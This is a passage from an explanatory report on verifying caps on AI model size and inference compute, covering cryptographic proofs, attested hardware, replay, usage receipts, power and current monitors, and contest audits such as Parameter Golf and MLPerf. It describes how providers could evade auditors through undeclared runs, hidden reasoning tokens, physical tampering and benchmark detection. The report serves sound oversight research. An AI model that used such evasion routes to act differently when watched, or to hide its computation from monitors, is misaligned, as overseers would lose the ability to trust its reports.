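4. The provider uses the commitment to prove that g(4, 7) is indeed 44.

If the provider had claimed a sum of 12, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so the random x would almost certainly expose the false expression. With 2^n hidden numbers, the procedure takes n rounds. In practice, a hash of the previous messages replaces the auditor's random choices, which turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later. A zero-knowledge version also hides the values exchanged.

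*NanoZK* (2026) keeps the weights and the customer's input secret, and makes the model's output and a commitment to the weights public. The verifier compares the commitment with the one published for the model and then checks the proof.

### Proving the structure of a hidden model

A verifier checks a proof against a fixed description of the calculation, including the number of layers and the dimensions of every matrix. A valid proof therefore also shows that the hidden model has this structure. The auditor can use the dimensions to calculate the number of parameters and the operations per token. The provider could show that the weights are 4-bit codes by proving that each one appears in a table of 16 permitted values.

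A cryptographic proof would let a company show that a secret model has fewer than, say, 40 billion parameters. It would not show how many bytes the model takes up on the company's servers or how much memory it uses, because the proof covers the calculation and not how the computer stores the numbers.

### The largest models proved so far

The largest model with a published proof system for its inference appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the system, FlashProve, and suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The weights came from a 4-bit release, so the proofs are about a compressed model.

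*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to verify. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

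Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system for smaller models that proves more about each answer.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost relative to inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Checks every token of an answer | Optional, by a looser rule | Yes |
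| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the most probable token after a given text. This leaves the same loophole as fingerprints, because a larger model could have written the text up to that point. Sable proves every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops, all of which a size limit requires. But Solberg calculates that a provider with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 proofs, so for now Sable suits mainly models that anyone can download. No published system seems to both prove every part of an answer and keep the weights secret at the scale of Llama 4 Maverick.

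Cryptographic proofs have become much faster to produce. Karvonen and colleagues called them impractical in 2025 because zkLLM, a 2024 system, would have taken 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model one at a time. Sable proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, for 6.4 cents.

Xia and colleagues explain that the overhead is still so large because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits, and because the provider has to account for every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 6 × 10^11 intermediate values. Storing weights in fewer bits does little to reduce this work. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested versions of GPT-2 and found that text length affected proving time much more than weight precision did.

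A provider can save work by proving only part of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides Llama 2 70B into 163 pieces, commits to the values that pass between them, and proves two fixed pieces and three chosen at random from the other 161. The proofs took 1,259 seconds for text of at most eight tokens, and computing the answer in whole numbers took far longer. A provider that falsified just one of those 161 pieces would escape detection about 98 percent of the time on a single answer.

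*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the provider reveals only a few paths through the network. Committing to all the values took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. The method gives weaker assurance than a full proof and less secrecy, since the provider has to reveal the weights along each path.

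A proof covers the whole-number version of a model, which differs somewhat from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B had the same most probable token as the 16-bit model at only 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. A provider that uses Sable must serve the whole-number version to its customers, and a certificate should name that version and be based on tests of it.

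Software errors are another risk. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

### Attested hardware

With attested hardware, the auditor relies on a statement signed by a chip. The process has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it, and a protected part of the hardware stores the results. For a size limit, the approved software must also hash the model's weights when it loads them.
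2. **Signature.** The auditor sends a random number. The hardware signs it together with the stored hashes, using a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old statement.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software and the certified model.

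The same check can control access to data. noze describes a 2025 design by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs in which a separate server releases decryption keys only to a machine with the expected measurements. Anthropic wants to use this to protect its weights and customers' data, which should be "only readable within servers that can prove themselves trustworthy". Its report called the design an early sketch.

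*Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, May 2026), a survey, names Nvidia's H100 and newer Blackwell generation as the practical choice among current chips. It also mentions Tinfoil's Modelwrap, a product that ties the hardware's measurement to a commitment to the model's weights. A size audit needs this link because a measurement of the software alone would not identify the model.

The auditor has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and design the chip without exploitable flaws. Someone also has to read the approved software, because it could have a valid signature and still forward difficult questions to a larger model elsewhere.

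Physical access is a more serious problem. According to noze, Nvidia's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its guarantee. That exclusion is acceptable for a customer who rents a machine from a reputable cloud company and worries about hackers, but in a compliance audit, the party being audited owns the machine and can work on it undisturbed for months. A regulator that relied on attestation would also need seals, cameras or inspections.

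### Cost, secrecy and trust

| | Replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | One re-run per sampled answer | About 70 to 95 times inference per proved answer, with FlashProve | Little |
| Access to the weights | The auditor's computer needs them | The provider keeps them secret | The auditor needs only their hash |
| Whom or what to trust | The auditor and the reference software | The cryptography and the verifier program | The manufacturer, the approved software and the physical security |
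| What it shows | The declared model reproduces the recorded answers | The committed model produced the proved output | The machine loaded the approved software and model |

Replay looks like the best choice when the auditor is allowed to use the weights. It takes little computation and works with ordinary chips and software, and exact replay leaves a provider very little room to cheat. Cryptographic proofs are worth the extra computation when the weights must stay secret or when rival governments would not trust each other's inspectors or chips.

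A provider only needs to prove a random sample of its answers. If it commits to all its records and the auditor then requests proofs for 300 random ones, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of catching a provider that used another model for 1 percent of its answers. At Sable's speed, proving 300 answers of 4,096 tokens each would take less than eight hours on one graphics card and cost about 19 dollars.

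### Runs that nobody declares

All of this evidence covers only runs that the provider has declared. Even a perfect proof that the 35 GB model wrote one answer doesn't show what the company's other chips were doing. They could be running the 140 GB original for favoured customers, or a much larger model that the company has never mentioned. Attestation has the same gap, because a company can run unattested chips elsewhere.

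A limit on inference compute is the hardest to verify with proofs. An auditor can calculate exactly how many operations a proved run required, but the sum of all proved runs is only a minimum for the provider's total. A provider could also generate a hundred answers, keep the best and declare only that one. Sable makes this harder by deriving the seed from a random number that the customer supplies, so the provider cannot simply try other seeds.

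Exact replay can expose some undeclared work, but only if it ran in the same batch as a declared request. If a provider reports a batch of four requests and secretly adds a fifth, the rounding of the other four may change, which would make the replay fail. But Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, as did all batch sizes when the model read prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Some newer software, such as DeepSeek's for its V4 models, makes the results independent of batch size. This makes honest runs easier to reproduce but prevents replay from exposing added requests. Cankaya suggests that regulators could require software whose rounding depends on batch size. Even then, work in separate batches or on other chips would leave no trace in the declared answers, so an auditor would have to look for it in the data centre itself.

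## Measuring inference compute in use

A provider that serves exactly the certified 35 GB file can still exceed a limit on inference compute, because the file determines the compute per token but not the number of tokens. With 70 billion parameters, the model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

| Use of the same file | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| An answer of 500 tokens | 500 | 7 × 10^13 |
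| The same answer after 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 20,500 | 2.9 × 10^15 |
| The best of ten such answers | 205,000 | 2.9 × 10^16 |
| A thousand copies of the model, each doing this once | 205 million | 2.9 × 10^19 |

These figures exclude the prompt and attention. Only the first use would meet a cap of 10^15 FLOP per answer. Running more copies doesn't change the compute per answer, but it raises the provider's total compute, which matters under a cap like Aguirre's on the rate of computation. An auditor therefore needs to know how many tokens each request used and how much computation all the provider's chips performed.

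### Hidden reasoning tokens

An auditor can count the tokens in a visible answer by running the text through the model's tokenizer. But most commercial reasoning models show only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o4-mini solved a word problem about a ship. OpenAI billed 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were hidden. An auditor who counted only the visible answer would have underestimated the output by a factor of about nine.

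The figure of 2,624 comes from the provider. To check such figures, Wang and colleagues introduced a prediction method called PALACE in August 2025:

1. The provider releases a sample of questions with the model's full reasoning and answers.
2. The auditor trains a small language model, with one to three billion parameters, to predict the length of the reasoning from the question and answer. Each prediction earns a reward of 1 minus its relative error, so a guess of 1,500 tokens earns 0.75 if the true number is 2,000.
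3. For each request under audit, a classifier picks a version of this model that specializes in mathematics, code, medicine or general questions.
4. The auditor compares the prediction with the provider's count and flags large differences.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it, both of which show their reasoning. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33 percent of the true number. In one setting, 63.81 percent of predictions were correct, while none of the other methods they tried reached 50 percent. This is still rough, since a "correct" prediction for the ship problem could be anywhere from about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens. Adding up predictions over many requests cancels random errors, but not a bias that all the predictions share.

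The method is better for checking bills than for checking compliance with compute limits. It estimates how much reasoning a similar question normally takes, so it can expose a bill that is far too high. It is poor evidence that a provider used no more compute than it reported, because an unusually long run may end in an ordinary answer. The auditor also has to trust that the provider's sample is genuine.

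A regulator could require providers to use the same token count for billing and for reporting compute against a cap. Providers that charge by the token gain from overcounting, but those close to the cap gain from undercounting, so the two incentives would partly offset each other. This wouldn't work for subscriptions, free services or a company's own use of its models.

### Signed usage receipts

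An auditor can ask for a signed record of the count instead of predicting it. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes TokenProv, a system that provides such records, designed for AI agents that may call a model many times to complete one task. The calls often go through a broker, a company that chooses which provider handles each one, and the user sees only the final result and a total bill.

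1. The user signs an authorization that lists the permitted models and limits the number of calls, the tokens and the cost.
2. Each call gets its own identifier. When the agent's software passes it to the broker, and when the broker passes it to the provider, both sides sign the handoff.
3. The provider issues a receipt with the token counts and the charge.
4. The auditor checks that every call a provider accepted has exactly one receipt, and then recalculates the bill.

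Anyone who kept a copy of a signed handoff can send it directly to the auditor, which would reveal a call missing from the bill.

The receipts would also be useful for a compute limit because they give five counts: prompt tokens processed, prompt tokens reused from a cache, tokens newly written to the cache, reasoning tokens and output tokens. With these, an auditor can apply a rule that counts only the tokens the hardware processes, or one that counts everything the user sends. To convert the counts to FLOP, the auditor also needs the model's dimensions and number of active parameters. The receipts don't separately count the rejected tokens from a draft model, so a cap that includes those would need a sixth count.

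In tests with five models, servers that issued signed receipts handled 94.4 to 107.4 percent as many requests as ordinary servers. The figures above 100 presumably reflect variation between runs. The extra processing took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. Du and colleagues also submitted 1,600 dishonest audit queries with valid signatures, and the auditor's checks rejected all of them.

These guarantees assume that the signed evidence is sound. A provider can inflate any count based on evidence it controls, even if it signs the count. TokenProv therefore lets the auditor require attested hardware or a cryptographic proof that ties the count to the actual run. The provider can commit to the necessary data immediately and produce the proof only if an audit requires it. In a trial with eight calls, deferring the proof reduced the time the protocol added from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds.

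Receipts cover only calls made through the system. A company that runs a model for its own research has no customer to send a receipt to, so an auditor who wants the company's total compute has to start from its chips.

### Accounting for a whole data centre

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this approach compute accounting. The auditor works out how much the chips could have done and subtracts everything that the operator can explain:

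unexplained remainder = capacity × time − verified declared work − idle time

Suppose a hall has 1,000 H100 chips and the audit covers 30 days, for a total capacity of 720,000 chip-hours. The operator declares 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and the auditor confirms this by replaying a random sample. An H100 can do about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations per hour at its rated speed, but real programs run slower. At 40 percent of the rated speed, the declared work takes 500,000 chip-hours. If the chips were idle for another 190,000 chip-hours, 30,000 are unaccounted for, or about 4 percent of capacity.

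Suppose the auditor knows the utilization (the fraction of rated speed that the programs reached) only to within 10 percent of its value, and the idle time to within 5 percent.

| Chip-hours | Best estimate | Smallest remainder | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity × time | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Declared work, at 40, 36 and 44 percent utilization | 500,000 | 555,600 | 454,500 |
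| Idle time | 190,000 | 199,500 | 180,500 |
| Unexplained remainder | 30,000 | −35,100 | 85,000 |

The possible error is larger than the remainder. The auditor can't rule out 85,000 unexplained chip-hours, enough for 3 × 10^23 operations at the rated 16-bit speed. The chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so an auditor who doesn't know the number format has to allow for 6 × 10^23. Adding the declared work brings the highest possible total to 1.3 × 10^24. The auditor could therefore certify that the hall met a monthly cap of 1.5 × 10^24 operations but not a cap of 10^24, even though the declared work is well below both.

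Utilization is the hardest of these quantities to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. One cautious approach is to assume that the operator's programs were as efficient as possible. If the best achievable utilization in this example were 60 percent, the declared work would account for only 333,000 chip-hours, and the remainder would grow to 197,000. More than a quarter of an honest operator's capacity would then appear unexplained if its software was slow. The problem is worse for inference, because utilization is very low when a chip generates text for only a few users at a time.

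Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring chips from outside works best where a small undeclared fraction would do little harm. They expect that to be true mainly in the early years of an agreement, before algorithms improve much. The method also covers only data centres the auditor knows about. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards to find other data centres.

A regulator can avoid most of these difficulties by capping capacity instead of use. The 1,000 chips in the example cannot do more than 5.2 × 10^24 8-bit operations in 30 days, whatever the operator runs on them. If the cap is above that figure, the auditor only has to count the chips and confirm their rated speed. A capacity cap would restrict how many chips a company may own or switch on, so an operator with inefficient software could do less useful work under the same cap.

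### Instruments for the account

When capacity alone exceeds the cap, the auditor needs other evidence to reduce the unexplained remainder.

| Instrument | What it observes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Data that enters or leaves a group of chips | Detailed design; many parts are on sale |
| Timing challenge | Spare arithmetic capacity at that moment | Laboratory measurements |
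| Memory challenge | Whether memory is free or holds particular data | Early experiments |
| Chip counters | Clock speed, memory traffic, energy use | Already in chips, but the owner can alter the readings |
| Chip licence | Whether a chip has permission to run | Proposal |
| Power meter | Total energy, or its pattern over time | Meters exist; tests used single chips or simulated data |
| Current probe | Rapid changes in a chip's supply current | Tested on one chip |

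**Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator keeps the data. As in replay, the auditor later picks some hashes at random, and computers in a secure facility re-run the matching requests. A simple glass splitter on the outgoing fibre lets the operator see everything the tap sends, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

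Ordinary replay covers only what the operator declares, whereas a tap records everything that crosses the boundary. The tap makes it difficult to get the results of undeclared work out of the building unnoticed, provided that guards and inspectors ensure that no other connection exists, but it does not stop the work itself. Hidden reasoning may never cross the boundary, so the auditor would have to learn its length from the replay.

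In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests that replay could also help measure utilization. The auditor could use the batch sizes and routines confirmed by exact replay to simulate how busy the chips should have been, then compare the result with the number of tokens they produced. Cankaya mentions that other researchers were working on such accounting but had not yet published it.

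Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Cankaya cites Deutsche Börse, which has 60 devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their own device in a few months. The operator of an AI data centre would also have to explain any traffic other than requests and answers, and it is still unclear what that traffic includes. Taps on the connections between chips would show much more, but Baker and colleagues warn that manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

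**Timing and memory challenges.** In a timing challenge, the auditor sends a chip a calculation of known size and measures how long the answer takes. For example, multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows takes 8.8 × 10^12 operations, or about 9 milliseconds at an H100's rated speed. If the chip normally needs 12 milliseconds but now needs 24, other work may be taking up half of its capacity. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested several such calculations, including some that run in parallel and others that must run step by step. They describe the results as heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. Each challenge also takes computing time and electricity from the operator's own work, and doesn't measure use between challenges.

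A memory challenge is more directly useful for a size limit. The auditor fills a chip's free memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight deadline. Local memory responds in roughly 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, according to Cankaya. If the auditor fills 40 of a chip's 80 gigabytes and the chip keeps returning the data on time, the model and its working data can occupy at most the other 40. Filling all the working memory in a group of servers would take tens of minutes. Nobody seems to have shown that a probe elsewhere on the network can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's, so the auditor may need a probe next to each machine.

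AI chips already record much of what an auditor wants to know, but Monfared and colleagues note that a user with privileged access to the computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. The counters are good enough for the good-faith estimates that Aguirre's scheme would start with, but not for auditing a company that might cheat.

Baker and colleagues think secure counters inside the chip could eventually give the most precise measurements. But the auditor would have to trust the chip's designers and manufacturers, and insecure chips already in use might need replacing. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues also discuss servers that shut down unless their owner complies with the rules, and licences that could disable undeclared servers. A licence for a fixed number of chip-hours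 would enforce a capacity cap without anyone having to measure the work. It would also let whoever issues the licences switch off other people's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown.

### How much a power meter can tell

A power meter on the supply cable works independently of the operator's chips and software. Every operation takes energy, but the amount varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on an Nvidia A100. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers it processed, and the idle chip drew between 63 and 96 watts. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different amounts of computation.

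Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most undeclared work a chip could be doing for a given reading, as a fraction of what it could do at full speed in the declared number format. Each row of the table adds to what the auditor knows or assumes in the rows above.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Possible undeclared work |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
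| The energy that the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Any undeclared work uses as much energy per operation as the language-model layers they tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded and running throughout | 0.059 |

The first figure is an upper bound, and it exceeds 1 because undeclared work could use faster 8-bit arithmetic. The true value for the tested chip is at least 0.41. Anywhere in that range, a meter alone is weak evidence of how much computation took place.

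The lower figures depend on strong conditions. Re-running the declared work helps only if the auditor also knows the chip's clock speed during the original run, and nobody has a deployable way to measure that independently. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near 1. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the undeclared work and the state of the chip. If those assumptions held for the hall of 1,000 chips, the 0.059 bound would leave the equivalent of about 42,000 chip-hours unexplained, half of the 85,000 in the worked example. But Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for many chips together, and they read the energy from the A100's own counter. A meter on the supply cable would also measure cooling and conversion losses, making the result less precise.

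Power use reveals more about the kind of work chips are doing. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In tests using only simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. It needed only two readings per second from a meter for the whole facility. However, it also flags other work with a similar rhythm.

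### The supply-current study

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a finer measurement in November 2026. He clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, trained a model or ran inference. The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers. It learned the patterns of the declared work (reading prompts, generating tokens and standing idle) and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of model training.

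The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. When run as a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm if three of five successive windows looked wrong. It detected all 188 episodes of training during declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate would be too high for a large data centre. If each of 1,000 chips had its own monitor and performed equally well, inspectors would face about 114 false alarms an hour. The rate is also uncertain, because the chip was active for only 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. The one false alarm came while the chip was idle, and the data for token generation are compatible with up to six an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters, and nobody has tried the method on a model spread over many chips.

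The monitor depends on good recordings of the declared work. When Kimpson left out the idle recordings, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of the idle time, which an inspector would notice immediately. Other faults in the recordings can make it miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly check that the monitor still detects known training. A company that serves many models would have to record every kind of work it declares, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works when there are many kinds.

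An alarm means that the chip did something other than the declared work, but not necessarily training. When the chip ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. An alarm would be a good reason for an inspection under a ban on training, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty. The method would help much less with enforcing a cap on inference compute. It can separate training from declared inference, but it does not measure FLOP per answer, because a model generates tokens in the same way whether it writes 500 or 20,000.

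## Audits of compressed models under published rules

No regulator appears to have checked a deployed model against a legal cap on its size or inference compute. But organizers of contests and benchmarks regularly check compressed models against published rules, and three schemes that ran in 2026 show how well this works.

| | Parameter Golf | MLPerf Inference | Resilient AI Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
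| Organizer | OpenAI | MLCommons | France, India and UNESCO |
| Main rule | At most 16,000,000 bytes and ten minutes of training | Minimum accuracy on a given model | Minimum quality on a given model |
| Ranking | Prediction of text | Speed or energy | Energy |
| Evidence from entrants | Weights, code, training log | Code, test logs, account of changes to the weights | Weights, settings, account of the method |
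| Reviewer | OpenAI | Competitors, sometimes an auditor | A French public body |
| Published result | 61 verified entries | Results from 24 organizations in version 6.0 | Three winners, no scores |
| Main weakness | Far more entries than people could inspect | Entrants vote on their own cases | Outsiders cannot check the ranking |

### Parameter Golf

In March 2026, OpenAI challenged the public to train the best language model that fits into 16 MB (16,000,000 bytes), counting both the program code and the compressed weights. During evaluation, the program could not use the network, and any outside data it used also had to fit within the limit. Entrants had ten minutes to train the model on eight H100 chips and another ten to evaluate it. At 6 bits per weight, 16 MB holds about 21 million parameters, less than 1/5,000 of the number in GPT-OSS 120B.

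These rules settle most of what makes a size limit ambiguous, including the unit, which files count and how outside data is treated. One gap remains, because imported software libraries apparently did not count toward the limit.

The score was bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) / (number of bytes in the text)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text of 20 bytes consists of five tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/256. Encoding them takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 8 = 20 bits, so the score is 1.0. Lower is better. Dividing by bytes makes the scores of models with different tokenizers comparable.

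OpenAI's own simple model scored 1.2244. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that the best verified entry had reached 1.058 by the April 30 deadline, 13.6 percent lower than OpenAI's model. The day after the deadline, OpenAI accepted an entry that scored 1.057.

### How the size limit moved work into computation

With the number of bytes fixed, entrants looked for improvements that took up no space, and many of these required more computation instead.

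One of the largest improvements came from changing how the program read the test text. The original program cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and scored each block separately, so the first token in a block had no context and the average token had only 512 tokens of it. Entrants replaced the blocks with a sliding window that moves forward 64 tokens at a time and scores only the newest 64, so each of them has at least 960 tokens of context. This takes 1,024/64 = 16 times as many passes through the model. The change left the model's weights as they were and lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total improvement.

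405 submissions repeated layers, which adds depth but no bytes. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the first leaderboard entry to make this work repeated only layers 4 and 5, starting midway through training.

Other entrants kept training the model during the evaluation. In an approach that OpenAI accepted, the program scores a passage, trains a small add-on to the model on that passage, and then scores the next one. It discards what it has learned at the end of each document. Scoring must come first, because a model that trains on a passage before scoring it has already seen the answers. Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe a later variant, which the best entries used, as adapting to the whole test text before scoring. That would break the rule if taken literally, so the description is probably imprecise.

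Training during evaluation complicates a size audit because the weights that produce an answer are no longer the ones in the file. An auditor can still certify the file's size, but test results for the original weights may not apply to the model after this training.

The ten-minute evaluation limit capped this extra work, though loosely. At their rated 16-bit speed, eight H100s can do about 4.8 × 10^18 operations in ten minutes, enough to process about 1.2 × 10^11 tokens with a model that needs about 4 × 10^7 operations per token. A legal cap on bytes alone would not limit this work at all. Developers would probably exploit that quickly, since the sliding window appeared within the first six days of the contest.

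### Reviewing 1,810 submissions

Entrants had to give OpenAI the weights, settings, code and training log, along with a script that runs everything and a short explanation. To claim a record, they also needed several training runs showing that the improvement was unlikely to be due to luck. OpenAI reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard and confirmed that each was a record when the entrant submitted it.

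Paudel and Sheshappanavar count 61 verified entries among 1,810 separate submissions, or about 3 percent. Most of the others have only the score that the entrant reported.

The obstacle to checking more submissions was reading their code, not computing power. Ten minutes of training and ten of evaluation on eight chips take 2.7 chip-hours, so OpenAI could have run all 1,810 submissions once in about 4,800 chip-hours. That is less than a sixth of what Nvidia needed to distil one of its Minitron models. But rerunning a submission reproduces an invalid score as well as a valid one. Somebody has to read the code to find out whether a program trains on the test text before scoring it, and at times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day.

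OpenAI therefore built a triage bot with Codex, its coding agent, to flag submissions for human review. Coding agents had also caused part of the problem. The great majority of entrants mentioned using them, many submissions were small changes to existing leaders, and when an invalid entry scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied the invalid idea. (The contest's terms excluded submissions generated by a bot, a rule that OpenAI evidently did not apply to coding agents.)

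Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 submissions with reported scores below 0.9 because they suspected that test data had leaked into the model. They applied this cutoff without investigating the entries, and it probably missed some invalid ones. Their strongest finding concerns n-gram backoff, which mixes the model's predictions with counts of short text sequences. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, those with n-gram backoff averaged 0.080 lower than the rest. Since the rest averaged less than 1.10, the n-gram group must have averaged less than 1.02, which is better than any score OpenAI verified. The apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on unverified scores.

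In the last phase of the contest, participants fixed an off-by-one error in how the organizers' measuring program handled the start of a document, which had biased scores for some documents. Changes to the tokenizer also received extra scrutiny, because overcounting the bytes in each token lowers the score without improving the predictions.

None of the problems that OpenAI or Paudel and Sheshappanavar describe involved a file over 16 MB. The size rule was easy to enforce, and nearly all the work went into checking whether the performance was genuine.

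### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference compares how fast computer systems run given models. It doesn't cap size or operations, but compression makes a model faster, so MLCommons has to decide how much compression to allow. For version 6.0, for example, AMD ran Llama 2 70B with 4-bit numbers and published instructions for reproducing the result. Version 6.1 followed on September 16, 2026, and AMD's entries again included GPT-OSS 120B, according to Mathews (2026), *Posts by Neha Mathews*.

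The benchmark has two main divisions. According to Embedded Computing Design's *MLPerf*, entrants in the closed division may quantize the model they receive but may not retrain or prune it. The open division allows more changes. A model such as AMD's version of Llama 3.1 405B with some layers removed could compete only there.

A quantized model must also stay accurate. For several older benchmarks, MLCommons requires 99 or 99.9 percent of the target accuracy, depending on the category. Newer benchmarks have fixed targets: GPT-OSS 120B must reach 82.92 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, 74.95 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 84.68 percent on the programming test LiveCodeBench. The system attempts each problem three to eight times to reduce the effect of chance.

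Because the accuracy and speed tests for this model use different texts, an entrant could use careful settings for the accuracy run and cheaper ones for the speed run. Version 6.0 introduced two tests to prevent it:

- **TEST07** measures accuracy on the science questions while the system runs in its speed-test mode.
- **TEST09** requires the average length of the summaries in the speed test to be within 10 percent of the reference, which permits about 1,125 to 1,375 tokens.

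Without a length rule, an entrant could make the model finish sooner by shortening its answers. TEST09 checks only the average length, so a system could still shorten some answers and lengthen others.

The rules for draft models, which guess upcoming tokens in speculative decoding, are stricter than those for the main model. In one DeepSeek-R1 test, entrants may use speculative decoding, but only with the official draft model, which they may not retrain or quantize. This prevents them from tuning the draft model to the test questions, which would raise the share of accepted guesses and make the system look faster than it would be on other text.

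MLCommons has also prohibited benchmark detection since at least 2019, which means systems are not allowed to recognize the test and behave differently. A provider would be doing the same thing if it recognized an auditor's requests and used its certified model only for those.

#### Review by competitors

The evidence that entrants provide resembles the manifest that Liu and Tsai proposed for compressed files. Under the submission rules as of May 2024, it includes:

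- the starting weights and any changes to them;
- the number formats of the weights and inputs;
- the random seeds, if a change to the weights involved chance;
- the model itself, if others could not regenerate it exactly;
- the logs of the speed, accuracy and compliance tests.

The rules are stricter on some points than on others. Entrants may describe some steps in prose instead of supplying code, and for systems not yet on sale, they may use private programs and provide only a checksum.

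MLCommons' *Submission Generation* describes a program that checks an entrant's files before they are uploaded. Other entrants then do most of the reviewing. MLCommons ranks entrants by the number of results they submitted and pairs them off down the list, so that each reviews at least one other. A reviewer who finds a violation has to cite the lines of code and the rule. There is about a week for filing objections, another for deciding them and a third for corrections.

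If the review committee cannot agree, every submitting organization has one vote, even on its own case. MLCommons defends this as a balance of interests, since competitors sit on the committee too. (The last of several tie-breakers is a random number generator.)

Competitors can understand each other's code and have a strong reason to read it closely, but they also share an interest in lenient rules. The committee may waive a violation if it changes performance by less than 2 percent in total and does not affect the order of the results, provided that the entrant corrects it next time. Outsiders cannot judge how well the process works, because the committee's deliberations are confidential and MLCommons later deletes the private repository. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* reports a record 24 participating organizations, but outsiders cannot tell how many violations the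 reviewers found in that round.

After publication, any MLCommons member can still object to a result. A screening committee may then appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest, whose report remains confidential.

#### The audit

MLPerf Inference also has a formal audit. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, October 2022) describes the procedure, though MLCommons may have changed details since.

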